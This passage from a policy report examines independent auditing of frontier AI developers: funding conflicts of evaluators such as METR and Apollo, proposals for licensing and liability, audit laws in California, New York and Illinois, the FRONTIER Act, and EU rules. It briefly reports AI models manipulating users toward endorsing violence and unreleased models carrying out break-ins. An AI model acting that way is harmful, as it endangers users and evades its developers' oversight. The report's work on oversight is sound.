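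| Reviewer | Main funding | What developers supply | Possible source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Access and free use of models | Fear of losing access; social ties |
| Apollo Research | Fees, investors and some philanthropy | Fees and access | Repeat business; product sales |
| Transluce, in its OpenAI pilot | No money from OpenAI | Computing power, devices and desks | Hope of being invited back |
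| Accenture, at Anthropic | Its own business; a joint investment with Anthropic | A commercial partnership | Other business with AI companies |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Voluntary access | Government's interest in good relations with developers |

METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that developers normally charge for. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that METR had raised about $71 million in donor commitments in six months.

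Donations remove one conflict of interest, but people who give money to study AI disasters may be more interested in alarming findings than reassuring ones. A few funders also support much of the field. Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million in October to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it also gave Apollo Research startup funding, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*.

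Apollo Research now asks the companies it evaluates to pay market rates, arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in more established industries. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result. Staff with a financial interest in a company cannot take part in evaluating it.

Evaluators that also sell products can have a newer conflict of interest, which may be harder to manage. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a for-profit public benefit corporation, with money from venture investors and a separate team building tools to monitor AI agents. It planned to offer these tools first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, which could include the developers it evaluates. Apollo might then lose a sale by giving a harsh evaluation, much as Andersen might have lost consulting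 fees by giving a harsh audit. Apollo could also end up evaluating a developer's monitoring while selling a competing product.

Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. This is a useful protection, but Apollo published its conflict rules in 2025, before it had a product team, and they do not mention selling products to developers it evaluates. There is no public evidence that Apollo has softened a finding to win business. A rule against such sales would remove the doubt, but it would also limit Apollo's growth somewhat.

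Accenture raises the same question on a larger scale, because it sells consulting to companies that adopt AI. It began as Arthur Andersen's consulting arm but separated before Enron failed.

### Moving between reviewers and developers

Reviewers recruit from the same small group of experts as the companies they assess. Barnes, METR's founder, says it needs people who might otherwise work at leading AI labs, because developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train models. On its *Careers* page, METR advertises base salaries competitive with those at these labs.

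People move between AI developers and the organisations that audit them. METR, which is now examining OpenAI, began as a project of a research centre that Paul Christiano founded after working at OpenAI. He later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Apollo's first independent "mission director", Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and became one of its critics. His example suggests that a former employee may be tougher on a company than someone who never worked there.

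There is no known public count of how many people move in each direction between AI developers and auditors, so nobody can say how common the problem is. A strict cooling-off period could keep much of the available talent out of auditing. Barring people from reviewing their former employer for two years, and making them sell its shares, would exclude fewer of them than a ban from the whole field. Auditors who take jobs at companies they have reviewed also need a waiting period, for the same reason Anthropic's trustees do.

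### Standards with nobody to enforce them

Reviewers, developers and governments have begun to write standards for evaluators. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 and published a first statement of good practice, AEF-1. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) followed in May. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which comprises nine countries and the European Union, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) in July.

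The developers' guidance came earlier and was more cautious. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, described outside assessment as something to carry out "where appropriate".

Common standards should make reports easier to compare, but these documents are only guidance. No body comparable to the accounting oversight board inspects AI evaluators. If an evaluator skipped half its tests, a rival or former employee might expose it, but no inspector would routinely check.

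### Pooled funds and assigned auditors

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay into a shared fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would bring them together to start. No single company could then punish an auditor by withholding payment. But the companies could still cut their contributions together if they disliked the results, and an industry body is a poor choice to run the fund for long.

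A compulsory levy would be safer. If developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, enough for up to 100 audits at the lowest price Brundage and colleagues give for moderate assurance. They also suggest that insurers or business customers could pay, but recommend no particular model because there is so little evidence. Insurers want accurate estimates of risk, but only for losses up to the most they would have to pay out, and the worst AI disasters could cost far more.

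Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor. This seems worth doing even if there are few auditors to choose from. If only three groups were qualified and one had a conflict of interest, that body would have only two options, but the developer could no longer pick the more lenient one.

### Licences and lawsuits

A body that licenses AI auditors could also ban those that break the rules. Raji and colleagues want an audit oversight board to set standards, discipline auditors and decide whether they must rotate or stop selling other services. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors", whose standards a government would approve. Several of Brundage's coauthors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain business if audits became routine, though the oversight body would also make those groups' work harder.

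Gujarat's auditors were licensed, faced limits on repeat work and could be banned, yet they still filed false reports. A licensing scheme for AI auditors could fail in the same way if it checked only qualifications and paperwork. Inspectors would also need to read the audit files and repeat some of the tests.

Making auditors liable for harm caused by bad work would give them another reason to be careful. But a nonprofit with 50 staff could not compensate the victims of a major cyberattack, and the fear of a lawsuit might lead it to write reports too hedged to be useful. Liability makes most sense for auditors who knowingly mislead the public or claim to have run tests they didn't. An auditor who honestly missed a danger that nobody knew how to measure should not be bankrupted for it.

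### Researchers whom nobody invited

Some of the most independent auditors have no contract with the company they audit. They test public products without permission, so the company cannot choose them or cut their pay, but it can threaten to sue them. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

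Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which would protect researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed practices. This is probably the cheapest of the proposals, and it needs no funder. FAR.AI's work shows what outside testing can achieve. According to Founders Pledge, which funds charities, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would, when asked, try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google reduced Gemini's rate of compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points.

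Uninvited researchers cannot see internal models, staff messages or training records, so legal protection would not have helped them find the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face.

### Public auditors

Governments could do the most sensitive work themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein and colleagues drew on nine audit regimes, mostly from high-risk industries, to decide which work should go to public bodies and which to private firms. They want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Such tests involve sensitive information, and checking a developer's claims is expensive. Under public oversight, private firms could handle security and governance audits, along with tests that only require sending requests to a model.

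Brundage and colleagues note that governments often cannot match private salaries, but the size of the UK AI Security Institute suggests that a determined government can still build a serious team. The institute's staff do not need fees from developers, although they still rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country also has reason to avoid conflict with them.

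Public testers also make mistakes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between racial groups. Raji and colleagues say it therefore missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times likelier than white men to be misidentified. It took an uninvited study, *Gender Shades*, to draw attention to the gap. A public AI auditor would need the same kind of outside check, so it would have to publish enough of its methods for others to repeat its work.

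## What does the law require of boards and outside auditors?

Almost all outside reviews of AI developers so far have been voluntary. As of December 2026, Illinois is the only American state that will require leading AI developers to hire an outside auditor, starting in 2028. The law requires even less of boards. Apart from Delaware's general rules for directors and the conditions that two attorneys general attached to OpenAI's restructuring, American law mostly lets developers decide who inside the company is accountable for safety.

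### The audit clause in California, New York and Illinois

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 to check their compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.

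Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. A state working group on AI policy had recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but SB 53 does not require them. In an October 2026 reply that Mowshowitz reprinted, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

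New York came closer to requiring independent audits. The RAISE Act still required one every year when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* noted at the time that nobody had said whether planned amendments would keep the clause. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the audit among the provisions dropped from the law.

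Illinois then went further than either state when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and have it audited start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

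| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
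| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared such laws in only these three states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that matched existing industry practice had become law. Illinois's audit requirement is a partial exception, since developers do not yet hire outsiders every year to check whether they follow their own rules.

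### What developers must publish and report

All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, and they target the same extreme events. The engrossed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's rules on frameworks and model reports as identical to California's. When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part, though a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

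A compliance audit's usefulness depends on the rules it checks, and Anthropic has two sets. Its Responsible Scaling Policy covers some internal models. It wrote the other, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet California's law. Mowshowitz relays a criticism by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that this framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. But if an audit law applies only to the weaker document, companies have a reason to keep their more demanding promises out of that document.

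Illinois partly addresses internal use through reporting requirements. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal models, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California has a similar rule. New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, and large developers help fund the office.

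Deadlines for incident reports run from when a developer learns of the problem. They would not have shortened the seven months in which Anthropic failed to notice one of its models' break-ins, though they could stop a company that knows about a serious incident from delaying its report.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than eleven minutes. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and people harmed by a developer cannot sue under it, according to a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably cost it more in lost customers than the fine would.

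### Whistleblowers

Employees can report problems that an auditor has not thought to look for. California law prohibits retaliation against staff who work on serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

California's rule on employee warnings imposes one of the few duties in these laws that reach the board. A director who had received an engineer's warning under the rule could not claim that nobody had told them of the danger, as Blue Bell's directors could about the listeria, and shareholders might later find the warning in the board's records. But the law protects only employees responsible for safety, so an engineer in the sales department who came across a dangerous test result might not qualify.

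Illinois also requires confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). New York's legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act before passing it. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

### Licensed private regulators

The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its rules. Some legislators also want a licensed outsider to judge whether those rules are good enough.

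The idea draws heavily on "regulatory markets", a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private companies to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these private regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would monitor their results and withdraw licences from those that failed. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators and civil servants cannot write detailed technical rules as fast as the technology changes.

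As with Gujarat's pollution audits, the company being overseen would be the customer and might prefer the most lenient regulator. The market would therefore work only if the government could identify lax regulators.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have applied the idea to AI by having private bodies certify models or their developers. Certification was voluntary, so to encourage it, an early version of the bill gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill stalled that year.

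Supporters of the legal shield reasonably argued that without it, a careful developer would pay for scrutiny that its rivals avoided, and juries with no technical training would decide after an accident what the developer should have done.

The case against the shield is stronger. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to fix dangers that its certifier missed, and a shield removes that reason. It also shifts the losses from a bad certificate onto the people the model harms. Suppose a developer gets its certificate in March, and its staff discover in June that the model can disable hospital equipment. With a strong enough shield, the developer could leave the model on sale, and the hospital's patients would have to prove their case against a company that held a valid certificate. A state that wants developers to use verifiers can require it, as Illinois does with audits, without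 offering immunity in return.

Virginia's law on independent verification organisations only directs officials to study whether such a system would work, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal combines both kinds of check. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties by size, measured over the previous three years:

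- Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, would need a yearly compliance audit.
- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation.

Neither the auditor nor the developer could hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the result. The auditor would get timely access to the staff, records and systems it reasonably needed, including unredacted documents, but the developer could restrict note-taking and make the auditor read the documents on company premises. The lead auditor would have to sign the report. Within 30 days the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

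The verifier's job is much harder. It would assess whether a very large developer's safeguards were adequate, for internal models as well as public ones, and report at least every six months. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which no verifier knows how to calculate. For example, a verifier might have to weigh a one in 1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths against medical discoveries that might save more people, when experts' estimates of both could differ a hundredfold. Each verifier would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence, so two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

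The reporting procedure is better designed. The verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, which leaves the developer less room to bargain over the final wording. If the report arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to tell the verifier what it planned to fix. The verifier would have seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether those plans were enough. By 31 March, the developer would have to send the government a summary that included this opinion. Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

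The bill would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for missing these deadlines or refusing access. It would not itself require the developer to make the recommended changes, though later regulations could. If the verifier thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a provisional suspension order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful offenders could go to prison for up to ten years.

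This would give outside findings a route to someone who can stop a model, which findings from METR's reviews of Anthropic do not have. But no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way. If a danger were serious but not yet "present or impending", the developer's own managers would remain in charge.

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers, but not developers, from some lawsuits over catastrophes. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. If attackers used a verified model to cause $2 billion of damage to a power grid and nobody was hurt, the grid's owner could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied in its report. The bill forbids such lies but sets no fine for them.

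Some protection is sensible for small nonprofits, but shielding verifiers from claims over deliberate lies goes too far. The main threat to a bad verifier would be losing its licence, which the government must revoke if models the verifier approved lack adequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended a good enough remedy, but the developer failed to act. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, even though the developer still chooses and pays them.

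### Federal law and the states

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The text bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", and lawyers could dispute whether that phrase covers laws already in force.

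If the ban does reach existing laws, states would have to stop enforcing their rules as soon as the bill became law, because it sets no later start for the ban. The federal duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor would begin a year later. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, California could not enforce its current framework rule from that day, and nothing would replace it for twelve months. Delaying the ban until the federal duties began would avoid this gap.

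State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws. Their whistleblower protections would probably survive, because the listed subjects do not include them. This is important because the bill has no whistleblower section, although an earlier draft from the same sponsors, *The Great American AI Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026), did have one.

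The June draft would have restricted states more. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to a press release on Capitol Releases, the sponsors gathered comments for seven weeks and then narrowed the ban, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill. In another release there, Nat Purser of AVERI, which Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but still wanted improvements.

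*The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces state laws, because following a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. The three state laws on catastrophic risk are fairly consistent, however. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as substantially harmonised and as a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere. The extra annual audit that Illinois requires would cost a company with billions in revenue very little.

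Anthropic had also shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts that it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced. Calvin objected that it seemed meant to prevent states from blocking dangerous releases, while setting a very high bar for the federal government to block them. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A developer that helps write the rules for its own overseers has a conflict of interest, even if it has also supported some laws that its rivals disliked, as Anthropic has.

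In September, Senate negotiators were working on a different text. It would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. Eleven other AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor as of 17 September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

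### The EU's code of practice

The EU requires more of boards than any American state does. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries this risk. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

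Signatories to the code agree to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk. Somebody must oversee how the company manages risk, and the code suggests a board committee. Named managers must own each risk, others must support and monitor their work, and somebody such as the head of internal audit must give the board assurance that the system works. This closely resembles the three lines model that Jonas Schuett recommends. The company must also give these people enough staff, money and information. But the code lets the company make the release decision without requiring the board's consent.

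The code also calls for independent outside evaluations of a model, with two exceptions. A company can skip them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

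The second exception is understandable, given how few qualified evaluators exist, but companies could come to rely on it routinely. A company that offered poor access or an impossible schedule might find that nobody applied. The outside evaluators also only test the model. The code does not require a yearly audit of whether the company kept its promises, so Illinois will be stricter on that point.

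The EU's rules are strongest on enforcement. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times Illinois's fine for a first violation. Providers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of December 2026, the powers were too new for anyone to judge how firmly the EU would use them.

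### New York City's hiring law

Compulsory audits elsewhere suggest that enforcement matters as much as the wording of the law. Since July 2023, New York City employers have needed a yearly independent bias audit of any automated tool that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The employer must post a summary online and tell applicants about the tool.

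To test compliance for *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues could not say how many of the remaining employers had broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool fits. An employer that posted nothing might have had no such tool, might have decided that its managers had the final say, or might have ignored the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether such an employer is complying with the law or evading it.

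In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported on how the city had enforced the law. The city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

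Illinois should avoid the worst of this because its law applies to a few famous companies that meet a revenue test, so a missing audit will be obvious. But complaints will be just as unreliable. Members of the public cannot know that a developer skipped a test on an internal model, just as a rejected applicant rarely knows that an algorithm was involved. The attorney general's office will need staff who read the audit reports and question them without waiting for a complaint.

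New York City's law also does not require an employer to stop using a tool that does badly in its audit. The lawmakers expected publicity to shame employers into improving, but employers who posted nothing avoided that pressure. The Illinois audit depends on publicity too, although the attorney general can seek fines.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is a better precedent for large technology companies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audit to the Act and describes the audit as part of a shift from making companies describe how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

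Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers their handling of illegal content, advertising and risks to society, among other duties. An auditor cannot have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, cannot charge a fee that depends on the result, and must hand over to another firm after ten years. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, it must recommend changes, and the company then has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it will not.

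The act also requires each of these companies to have a compliance department that is independent of its business operations. The head of that department reports directly to the board, which must approve any decision to remove that person. None of the three state laws gives an AI developer's chief safety officer such protection.

The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Big accounting firms took on much of the work, which showed that a large audit market can form quickly once the law requires audits. The reports are weaker evidence that audits change how companies behave. Platforms judge their own compliance against benchmarks they supply themselves, and auditors had no settled standard to use instead for questions such as whether a platform had done enough about risks to elections. Auditors of AI safety frameworks will have the same difficulty.

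In December 2025 the Commission imposed the act's first fine, €120 million, on X (formerly Twitter) for misleading account verification, poor advertising records and obstacles for researchers. The audits did not lead to this fine; the Commission had opened its investigation two years earlier, before any audit report was due. It had its own investigators and the power to demand documents, so it did not have to wait for an auditor whom X had hired.
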